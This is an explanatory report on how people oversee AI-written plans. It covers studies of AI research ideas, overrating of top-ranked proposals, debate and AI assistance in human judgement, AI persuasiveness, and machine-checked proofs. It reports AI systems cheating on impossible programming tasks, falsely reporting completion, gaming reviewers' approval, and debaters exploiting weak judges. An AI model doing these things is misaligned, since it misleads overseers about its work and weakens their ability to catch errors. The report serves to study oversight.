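Most of the evidence so far concerns proposals that people wrote. AI systems can produce thousands at a time, all fluent and complete, so a reviewer can no longer take polish as a sign that someone has thought a plan through. Researchers at Stanford University tested whether this misleads reviewers by asking experts to score research ideas from people and from AI, and later paying other researchers to carry out some of them.

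### Scores before and after the experiments

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers to each write one idea for a better way to instruct language models. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, generated 4,000 ideas on each of the same topics. Only about 200 per topic were distinct, and the system ranked these to find the best. An AI model then rewrote all the human and AI ideas in the same style.

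Seventy-nine experts scored the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing who or what had written them. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. Novelty was the only advantage that held up in every statistical test. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85) and only weakly with how feasible they thought it was (0.10).

Both AI-written and human-written ideas were hard to judge. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half, the two halves agreed on which ideas belonged at the top or the bottom only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 72% for finished papers submitted to a leading AI conference.

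In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned ideas from this collection to 43 researchers, 24 of whom got an AI idea and 19 a human one. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out their idea and then wrote a short paper on it. 58 experts scored the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
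|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but the final differences were not significant when each project counted once. The follow-up is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas compared with the human ones, but only weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse.

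Reviewers who saw only the idea often assumed the method would work. Reviewers who saw the results criticised weak performance, high running costs and missing comparisons with earlier methods. The first group almost entirely overlooked the running costs and missing comparisons, although a careful reader could probably have found some of these problems in the proposals.

### How much of the fall was real?

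The researchers who carried out the ideas could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Six of the AI ideas called for people to rate the results, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. One reviewer had been excited by an AI idea because native speakers of several languages would take part, so promising an expensive study can evidently raise a proposal's score. But when Si and colleagues left out these six ideas, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

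The reviewers' standards may also have changed between the two experiments. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports such drift, based on 7,182 ratings by 57 researchers. But harsher standards would also have lowered the scores of human ideas, and those hardly changed except for the overall score.

Luck probably explains more. The 24 AI ideas averaged 6.0 for effectiveness before anyone carried them out, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the original experiment. Unusually high scores tend to fall on a second measurement because luck often contributes to them. The 19 human ideas started slightly below their group's average of 5.1. Measured from the full groups' averages, the AI ideas fell by about 1.4 points and the human ones by 0.3. This rough correction shrinks the difference between the two falls from 1.8 points to about 1.0, so more than half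 of it remains.

The original comparison also favoured AI, because the experts were comparing what looked like the AI system's best work with people's ordinary work. Each AI idea had ranked at the top of a large pool, while 37 of the 49 people had thought of theirs on the spot. On average, they rated their ideas as being in about the top 43% of their own past ideas.

### Newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, and no published study seems to have repeated both experiments with a recent model. The closest is *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which gave 11 reviewers a mixture of 96 proposals by six newer models and 96 research papers from 2026. The AI proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers for presentation and 20 points lower for expected success, on a scale from 0 to 100.

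These reviewers were not overly impressed by the AI proposals. They even gave one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, higher marks than the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution, but still thought its proposals less likely to succeed. The AI proposals faced much tougher competition than in the Stanford comparison, because they were judged against papers that researchers had already completed. None of the six models was among the strongest available. The reviewers also recognized 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, which may have lowered the scores, though they wrongly suspected 39% of the human papers too.

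AI-written proposals that resembled no paper from 2026 scored 26 points lower than the human papers on expected success, while proposals with a human counterpart scored 15 points lower. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unusual proposals were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. That may be right, but nobody carried out these proposals, and the reviewers may have marked them down for being unfamiliar.

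*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) judged ideas by experimental results instead of ratings. Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 each proposed 50 ideas, then wrote and ran the code to test them. The best idea from each model beat the existing method, which shows that newer models can produce ideas that work, at least in AI research. But the study identified those ideas by experiment, so it doesn't show whether reviewers would have recognised them.

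### What scientists like in AI ideas

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey of scientists' opinions. The researchers invited scientists who had written preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, to judge hypotheses that AI models had written about puzzles in the scientists' own work. The invitations covered 121,640 preprints, and 6,749 scientists took part. The researchers analysed 25,139 sets of ratings.

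The scientists favoured hypotheses that seemed likely to be true and that resembled their own, though they rated these as less novel. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue any AI hypothesis, however good they thought it was. Everyone knew that AI had written the hypotheses, so the survey can't separate opinions of the ideas from opinions of AI.

Bao and colleagues also found that every model predicted the absence of an expected effect far less often than people did. An overseer who reads only AI proposals would therefore see few predictions of no effect, which could make the set look more promising than it is.

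*Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) presents SciMuse, a system that suggests joint projects for pairs of scientists. At Germany's Max Planck Society, 110 research group leaders rated how interesting they found 4,451 of its ideas, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.4 and the most common rating was 1, but about a quarter of the ideas got a 4 or a 5. Ratings were lower when the proposed partner's field was further from the rater's own.

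In a small blind test with six of the group leaders, the average score was 2.47 for ideas by PhD students, 2.50 for those by GPT-4 and 2.58 for those by the much newer GPT-5.2. These differences could easily be due to chance. The students had only ten minutes per idea and no internet access, so the test doesn't show that AI ideas are as interesting as the best human ones.

The scientists in these two studies preferred nearby ideas, while evaluators in the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues were harsher on proposals close to their own field. These findings may not conflict, because the scientists were saying what they would like to work on or hear more about, and the evaluators were judging the likely impact of other people's work. An overseer should therefore ask reviewers what they expect a plan to achieve, not whether it appeals to them.

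### AI-assisted grant applications

Scientists also use AI to help write their own applications. Qian, Wen and colleagues (*The Rise of Large Language Models*, 2026) obtained confidential applications from two large American universities, about 4,100 to the NIH and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF). They also studied the public summaries of about 131,000 grants from the two agencies. They used each summary's vocabulary to estimate how much AI had contributed to it, since AI models use some words more often than people do. Then they measured how much the summary differed in meaning from projects the same agency had funded the year before.

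The study found that applications with more AI help were less distinct from earlier funded work at both agencies. It compared each scientist's applications with others by the same scientist, which rules out the explanation that AI users are more conventional people. Among funded projects, an increase in AI use from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a drop of four or five places in a ranking of 100 by distinctiveness.

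The same increase in AI use was associated with about a four-percentage-point higher chance of funding at the NIH, but had no significant link to funding at the NSF. NIH projects with more AI help also led to about 5% more papers, but the number of highly cited papers was not significantly higher.

Qian and colleagues tested whether AI had made only the wording more conventional. They had an AI model rewrite summaries from 2021, before such tools were common, without changing the content. The rewritten summaries were almost exactly as distinct as the originals, which suggests that the ideas themselves had become more similar.

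AI may not have caused the difference, since scientists may rely on it more for projects that were already safe. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Yifan Qian suggests that reviewers may reward incremental projects that are easy to carry out, and that AI helps applicants fit that pattern, but describes this as speculation. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026) warns that such projects may be less likely to advance their field. It is too early to know, because the study counted citations for only the first year or two after a grant.

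Ideas that come entirely from AI also resemble each other. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified the earlier studies that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers. They then asked nine AI models for a new idea based on the same earlier studies. Depending on the model, between 47% and 64% of the AI ideas aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the ideas in the published papers. A reviewer who reads only one such proposal may find it sensible, because the pattern is visible only across many proposals.

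### Too promising or too familiar

AI can therefore distort review by making a proposal look too promising, as at Stanford, where reviewers saw an exciting plan but no results. It can also make a proposal too similar to work that funders already support, as in the grant applications. These findings are compatible because AI had different roles in the two cases. The Stanford system had to invent ideas, avoid repeating itself and submit only its best, while most of the grant applicants were probably using AI to help present their own projects.

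The two distortions cause different problems for an overseer. A proposal that really resembles earlier projects is easier to judge, because those projects provide a base rate. But a funder could end up with too few unusual projects, and no one would notice by reading applications one at a time. A proposal that looks too promising can mislead the overseer about that plan. The worst case may be a plan without precedent that AI describes in familiar terms, because the overseer might then judge it by the record of projects it only appears to resemble. No study has tested how often this happens.

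### Five reasons AI errors may escape review

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-generated research may be harder to spot than errors in human research. Their subject is AI safety research, but most of the reasons would also apply to an AI-written proposal for a bridge.

| Reason | How an error escapes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation pressure | Training on people's approval removes the errors they notice and leaves those they miss | Indirect data from the Stanford experiments |
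| Alien mistakes | AI systems make errors that a person would not, so reviewers don't look for them | Examples, but no measured rate |
| Correlated research | Many results depend on the same mistake because similar AI systems produced them | Data on how alike the models' ideas and errors are |
| Volume | People have too much to read and cannot see how all the results depend on each other | Data from software, where reviewers comment less as output grows |
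| Arguments people can't follow | Nobody is able to find the error | Argument only, for research of this kind |

Bowkis and colleagues argue mainly from how AI systems learn, so most of their data come from other studies. They cite developers' tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29%. AI work can therefore contain serious errors and false reports, but Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

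The evidence on optimisation pressure is indirect because the Stanford researchers did not train the AI system to please reviewers. But they did something similar on a small scale when they chose the program that ranked its ideas. They tested how well it could tell which papers a conference had accepted, and it was right 71% of the time. The system therefore submitted the ideas that reviewers seemed most likely to approve, and the scores of these ideas fell more than those of the human ideas once people tried them. Optimisation pressure would produce this result, but luck and the size of the pool could also have contributed.

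An AI system might make an alien mistake such as putting the word "scheming" in the name of a file used to test whether another AI system is scheming, which would reveal the purpose of the test. A human researcher would be very unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. For the bridge, the equivalent might be a simulation that sets the weight of the lorries to zero at night.

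None of this evidence compares how often reviewers miss errors in AI work and in human work of the same quality. This comparison would be fairly easy to run in a field like programming, where researchers can find out afterwards which errors were there.

### The best of 10,000

A reviewer can overrate the winning proposal even if no one tried to impress the reviewer. Suppose 100 proposals are equally good, and reviewers' scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The proposal with the largest positive error gets the top score, which is too high by about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 proposals, it is too high by about 3.9. People also choose among their own ideas, but they don't write 10,000 proposals to choose from.

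A larger pool still gives the overseer a better proposal, though it also exaggerates more how good that proposal is. If the proposals' merit varies as much as the error in their scores, half of the winner's lead is real. The top-scoring proposal of 100 is then 1.8 points better than average and overrated by another 1.8. For the top-scoring proposal of 10,000, both figures are 2.7.

An overseer can also estimate the overrating and correct for it. An overseer who has all the scores can use Kahneman and Tversky's formula, which moves the winner's score back towards the average. If the proposals are all equally good, *r* is zero and the formula correctly gives the winner an average score. An overseer who sees only the winner has to ask how many other proposals there were and how much their scores varied.

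The Stanford results show what a discount might look like. The scores before and after the work were only weakly related, so this example assumes that *r* is 0.2. For an AI idea that reviewers rate 8 for effectiveness, the forecast starts from the AI ideas' final average of 4.13 and adds 0.2 × (8 − 6.00), which gives 4.5. For a human idea with the same rating, the forecast is 4.78 + 0.2 × (8 − 4.83), or 5.4. These figures apply to one old model in one field, and a new model would need its own record. Automated experiments can provide that record quickly for computer programs, but not for physical structures such as bridges.

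A discount based on typical errors also fails when a few errors are enormous. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 has a hidden flaw that raises its score by 6 points. A pool of 100 equally good proposals has about a 10% chance of containing such a flaw. A pool of 10,000 will almost certainly contain at least one, and a flawed proposal will almost certainly win. The detector designs that did well only at the frequencies where Krenn and colleagues had scored them had flaws of this kind. The overseer therefore needs a test that was not used in the search.

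Independent reviewers can also remove the ordinary kind of overrating. If a second group scores only the winner, and its errors are unrelated to the first group's, its score will be right on average. But some of the overrating will remain if both groups find the same things persuasive. Suppose a program picks the idea it scores highest from 200 equally good ones, and its errors have a correlation of 0.3 with those of the reviewers who then score the winner. On average, the reviewers' scores will still be too high by about 0.8 standard deviations of their usual error.

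The road authority should therefore find out how many designs the AI system considered before it proposed this one. The estimated saving is £100 million. Suppose the system compared 100 designs that would all cost the same, and its cost estimates are typically wrong by £20 million. The design that looks cheapest will cost about £50 million more than estimated, which halves the saving. The authority should then approve the design only if its chance of failure is below 12%, down from 22%. If the system compared 10,000 designs, the saving shrinks to about £23 million and the limit falls to less than 7%. At the 10% failure rate for first-of-a-kind structures, the authority should build the design if it was chosen from 100, but refuse it if it was chosen from 10,000, unless engineers who took no part in the search confirm the lower price.

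## Do debate and AI assistance improve human judgement?

When an overseer struggles to judge an AI-written plan, other AI systems could help by arguing opposite sides, answering questions or finding evidence. Researchers have tested all three methods, mostly on questions with known answers so that they could count how often people were right. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production, so the evidence comes almost entirely from experiments.

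Whether help works probably depends on whether the judge lacks information or concepts. The road authority's engineers lack both, because they have not read all the calculations and do not understand the AI system's new measure of steadiness. Two debaters could easily point them to the right page, which would be enough if they lacked only information. It is much less clear that a debate can teach a missing concept, and without it the engineers could read every page and still not follow the argument.

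### Experiments with hidden information

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested the simplest kind of help, a chat with an unreliable AI model. One group answered questions from specialist exams, and another had five minutes per question to answer questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. On the exams, people scored 57% alone and 75% with the model, whose own best score was 66%. On the stories, they scored 49% alone and 77% with the model, which scored 67% by itself.

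Each result comes from only four people, because the researchers left out one person per group who did far better than the rest without help. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) later reanalysed the data and found that, on the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The results may simply reflect people giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they did not. That works if the person and the model know different things, but it can't help with a plan that the person does not understand at all.

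The best-known result in favour of debate comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two AI models argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story that the judge could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning a single AI adviser and 60% with no help. People who can read the story score at least 89%, so debate made up for almost all of the missing information.

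A second debater helps here because it has also read the story and can quote what an adviser would leave out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in a similar 2023 experiment to human advisers who obscured the relevant evidence. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, software also confirmed that each quotation was real. They note that without this check, a dishonest debater could have invented a different story, and the judge would have had no way to find out. An unprecedented plan has no such text that debaters could quote to show whether it will work.

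In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges, which let them test nine tasks. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them. It also beat a judge answering alone when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In mathematics, logic and science, where the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate gave little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. Debate may therefore help mainly by passing on information. But the judges may also have been bad at judging debates, since developers train models mostly to answer questions directly.

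### Debates with nothing hidden

Two newer experiments tested people on subjects they could have read about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged factual claims, such as that cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones, before and after hearing from two AI debaters or one AI adviser. The AI systems could draw on scientific sources, so they still had more information than the participants.

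*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on ten unfamiliar technologies, including mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and had no special sources. Each person judged a single question, and about half started with a false belief about the technology.

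| Study | What the judges lacked | Accuracy before and after one adviser | Accuracy before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Research on COVID-19 | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Facts about new technology | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

The rise from 41% to 58% was statistically significant, but judges would have scored 50% on average by guessing. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged these debates. If they had all guessed, there was about a one in eleven chance that they would have scored 58% or more. So the experiment is good evidence that debate can make people doubt false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it leads them to the truth.

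Combining several judges' verdicts helped further. When Carro and colleagues counted groups' votes after the debates and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. In panels of copies of one AI model, discussion lowered accuracy somewhat, because judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. The road authority should therefore have its engineers reach their verdicts separately and then vote.

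Weaker AI models were less reliable judges of debates. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. An overseer therefore can't assume that a method that helps human judges will also help an AI judge.

### How often is the adviser wrong?

All three comparisons in the table favour debate, because the single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time. A real AI system would usually be right more often. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges' final answers were right in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and in 37% when it was wrong. If judges react the same way to an adviser that is right a share *p* of the time, their accuracy will be 0.37 + 0.47*p*, which exceeds debate's 70% when *p* is above about 0.7.

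Average accuracy is a poor guide, though, for an overseer whose main job is to catch bad plans. Suppose that 40% of designs like the new bridge would fail, and that a single adviser always argues for approval. With the same reactions, judges would approve 84% of the sound designs and 63% of the bad ones, so 33% of the approved designs would fail. If judges instead heard a debate and were right 70% of the time about both sound and bad designs, 22% of the approved designs would fail, right at the limit where the authority should refuse.

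Unlike most experiments, the studies by Recchia and colleagues used an adviser that was usually right. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language, after chatting with an AI model that had answered three of the four correctly beforehand. Half first read AI-written arguments for both answers. They scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's original answer. But in an exploratory analysis, the people who had read both sides were more accurate than the others when the model's original answer was wrong.

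The second study gave people much more time, about 20 minutes per question. 106 paid freelancers each researched 48 questions after seeing AI answers that were right 75% of the time. The half who also received an AI-written list of points to check scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%. Ten more people who had only a search engine also scored 73%, and two of them beat everyone in the group of 106.

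The freelancers' research often made them more confident in the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong. They seem to have counted every correct detail they found as support for its conclusion. An engineer who spent a week confirming the weights and dimensions in the bridge proposal could make the same mistake about the wind argument.

### Evidence without a verdict

AI help worked better when it left the conclusion to the person. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI fact-checker each checked the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to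 89.3%.

Accuracy rose again, to 91.3%, when the people could also see the AI's search results and selected quotations. That implies they got about 85% of the difficult sentences right. Showing them the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence as well made them rely on it too much. But as they gained practice, the evidence alone stopped helping, and the kinds of assistance that pushed them towards an answer did harm.

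A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found the same danger and less of the benefit. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan by an AI agent. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and an AI model 65.3%. They made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%. None of the methods for choosing between them achieved this consistently. On average, even the best methods did 0.3 points worse than using whichever of the two was more accurate.

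The researchers also showed people three possible answers from the AI, each with a short reason. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. But on questions the AI had got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The comparison was not a randomised trial, so other differences may have contributed. Still, an authority that measured only overall accuracy could miss that its reviewers had become worse at catching the AI's errors. It could reduce this risk by asking engineers to record their own verdict before they see the AI's, and by occasionally testing them on designs with a known flaw.

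### Has anyone tested a gap in concepts?

None of these experiments clearly tests whether help can make up for concepts a human judge lacks. Anyone who could read the science-fiction stories could answer the questions about them. The judges of claims about COVID-19 and new technology mostly lacked facts rather than concepts. Surgery and Lojban grammar are harder to learn, but people with only a search engine did as well as people with AI help, so much of what they lacked was probably information too.

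Kenton and colleagues used mathematics and science questions to test differences in skill, but the differences were between AI models. Among tests with people, the physics debates in which Barnes and Christiano first saw obfuscated arguments probably come closest to testing such differences. Obfuscated arguments are a discouraging sign, but the evidence for them comes from the debaters' experience, not from a measured rate of correct verdicts.

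Researchers could distinguish missing information from missing concepts by giving judges the full documents, a textbook and plenty of time. Judges who then answered correctly had lacked only information. Researchers could use the others to test whether debate can make up for missing concepts.

Chess would suit a test of whether debate improves human judgement, because both players can see the whole board, yet AlphaZero uses concepts that grandmasters lack. One group of grandmasters could hear one AI system argue for AlphaZero's move and another argue for the move each grandmaster had preferred, while a second group saw both moves without the arguments. However, debaters in chess can settle a dispute by playing the position out, which they couldn't do with the design of a bridge.

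In mathematics, judges from another field could choose between two strategies for proving a theorem, only one of which had led to a computer-checked proof. The right answer would be certain. Specialist science is more like the plans that overseers face, but a judge's mistake would be harder to interpret there. The judge might have lacked a concept, or only a single unpublished measurement.

### Debate among people

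Companies used forms of debate for strategic decisions long before AI could take part. In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup attacks a proposed plan without offering another. In dialectical inquiry, a second subgroup builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides argue. Everyone usually has the same documents, so the benefit can't come from revealing text that some participants haven't been able to read.

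In a 1986 laboratory experiment, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary consensus. Groups that used either method made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, and dialectical inquiry was better than devil's advocacy at revealing good assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their group's decision more readily. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's unchallenged advice. The advantage of dialectical inquiry was less clear.

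This is encouraging for plans in strategy, where nobody can look up the answer. However, the 1986 experiment measured the quality of written recommendations that no company carried out. The participants also argued about familiar kinds of business problems, so they probably had most of the concepts they needed. The road authority could cheaply appoint an engineer to argue against the bridge design, but that engineer would understand the new measure of steadiness no better than anyone else.

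### Persuasion without truth

AI systems are now better than expert humans at changing people's minds in writing, which could make any of these methods less safe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with crowd workers, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI systems shifted people's opinions on British policy by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, and the elite debaters shifted them by about 8.

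The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one system to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters with extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. People could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims. The share of false claims had a correlation of just 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

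Most of the effect faded within months, but an overseer may approve a plan before then. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less factually accurate.

These experiments tested one-sided conversations about opinions, and an opponent may give the listener some protection. When Khan and colleagues made their AI debaters more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, whereas a more persuasive single adviser made the judges less accurate. However, the judges in these debates could rely on verified quotations. If a judge cannot check either side's claims, the debater who makes more claims may win.

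Training debaters to win could make this worse. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which debaters trained with a weaker AI judge raised the judge's accuracy in mathematics but also learned to exploit its weaknesses. They cite another in which debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. An overseer can at least limit the number of claims. Khan and colleagues allowed 900 words per debate, and the authority could likewise allow each side ten claims about the bridge and ask for a test or calculation to support each.

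### An experiment that would settle it

The existing studies can't show whether debate helps people judge plans without precedent, because their questions have known answers and none grades plans by novelty. A better experiment would use finished projects whose results the judges have never seen:

1. The researchers collect plans for projects that have ended but whose results nobody has published. The AI debaters must not know the results either, or they could simply pass them on.
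2. Specialists who do not know the results grade each plan's novelty, using at least two measures in case the choice affects the result.
3. Judges read the full plan and take a short test on its main argument, which shows whether they lack the concepts to follow it.
4. The researchers randomly assign each judge to work alone, to question an AI adviser that chooses its own side, or to read a debate.
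5. Judges predict whether the project succeeded. The researchers compare their accuracy with that of the AI's own prediction, and look separately at the cases where the AI was wrong.

If debate helped only with familiar plans, or only judges who had passed the test, it would probably be giving judges information. If it also helped judges who had failed the test to assess the most novel plans, it could make up for at least some of the concepts they lacked. If the judges did no better than the AI's own prediction and caught few of its errors, the overseer could do without the judges.

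The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that judges working alone are right 60% of the time, and that debate raises this to 70% for familiar plans but adds nothing for novel ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 730 independent judgements in each of four groups, or nearly 3,000 in total. They would also need many different plans, because a hundred verdicts on the same plan are weak evidence about plans in general.

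Machine-learning experiments would be the cheapest and fastest option, but a smaller study using bridge decks would be more useful to the road authority. Before a wind-tunnel test, engineers could predict which of two unfamiliar decks will be steadier, some after a debate and some without one.

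## How far can a checked argument replace experience?

The judge who decides a debate may be wrong. In mathematics, a computer can instead check an argument line by line, whether or not anyone has proved anything similar before. For a plan to build a bridge, a checked argument gives only part of that certainty.

### A proof that overturned experience

In October 2026, AI refuted one of the most widely used assumptions in computer science, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* switches and a list of conditions. Each condition gives a position for three of the switches, and at least one of the three must be in its given position. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Under ETH, every method would need at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some constant *c* above zero.

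Many other results depended on ETH. For example, ETH implies that no method can find *k* people who all know each other in a large network much faster than trying every group of that size. But OpenAI's AI found an algorithm for 3-SAT whose exponent grows no faster than a multiple of *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*). For large enough *n*, this is smaller than any fixed fraction of *n*, so ETH is false.

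People had believed such hypotheses largely because of experience. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces notes from about two years earlier on a similar conjecture, about the 3SUM problem. The first reason in the notes for believing it is that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, though the notes add that this is not mathematical evidence. AI refuted that conjecture in October too.

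An outside view based on those failures would have made a refutation of ETH look very unlikely, but the proof made that record irrelevant. OpenAI published a version that a computer could check. Two days after the announcement, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it was safe to assume ETH was "toast", although he had not verified the proof himself.

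### What a proof checker leaves to people

OpenAI wrote the checkable version in Lean, a language in which every step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program called a proof checker tests each step. An overseer who relies on the checker does not have to trust the AI system that wrote the proof or even follow the argument.

The checker confirms that the proof establishes the statement as written, but people must make sure the statement means what they think it means. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared the Lean statement with the intended theorem and found that it correctly expresses a weaker bound that still refutes ETH. Checking the statement takes much less work than reading the proof because the statement is much shorter.

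People also have to examine the starting assumptions. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* offers a "machine-verified" proof that P is not equal to NP, which means roughly that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved quickly. The proof adds two axioms, both described as classical results. A checker accepts axioms without proof, and a single false one can make any statement provable. Fortnow still counted the problem as unsolved in November 2026.

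Even so, declared axioms are easier to find than hidden ones. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) argued that a published article claiming the same result had made an unwarranted assumption about every possible method of solving SAT. Someone writing that argument in Lean would have had to prove the assumption or declare it.

Checking a theorem also doesn't settle its practical consequences. The results that relied on ETH lose their support but may still be true. Szeider calculated that the new algorithm is no better than trying every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods people already use.

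### Two weeks to assess an attack

Cryptographers soon had to work out what another AI result meant in practice. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic showed several of them a set of findings about lattices, the high-dimensional grids that new encryption standards use to hide secrets. The main one was an attack that would run on future quantum computers. The proofs were machine-checked, but governments and companies were already moving to these standards and needed to know whether to stop.

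The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) answered two weeks later, in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes the group as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. The proofs showed how the computation needed for the attack grows with *n*, the size of each component of a lattice. The standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so an attack whose computation grows more slowly with *n* does not directly weaken them. The panel used AI models to help estimate the computation required, and found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the weakest versions of the standards.

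The panel recommended continuing the move away from the older systems, because much smaller quantum computers could break them. The panel could work quickly because the attack, though new, threatened familiar systems. Their designs were published, and the amount of computation earlier attacks required was known. Forecasting was harder, and although the panel expected the attack to improve soon, it could not say whether improvements would ever threaten the standards.

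Cryptography still depends on experience, since nobody has proved that the underlying lattice problems are hard. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote in a joint statement that systems earn trust by "surviving repeated attempts to break them". But the value of that record depends on who made the attempts. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an Anthropic model worked for about 60 hours on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and cut the estimated number of operations needed to attack one version from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still impractical. Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. Those weaknesses had always been there, so years of failed attacks by people were weaker evidence of safety than they had seemed.

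CIRG asked AI companies to report which systems resisted attacks by their models and how much effort they spent on each. Those reports would give cryptographers a record of how systems hold up against this new kind of attacker.

A security proof can't fully replace such a record, because it may start from a doubtful premise. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) criticises a 2012 paper that claimed to prove strong guarantees for one kind of lattice system. The proof assumes that certain problems about "ideal lattices" are hard, and the blog argues that no expert today would recommend relying on that assumption. If so, the system could be insecure even if every step of the proof is valid.

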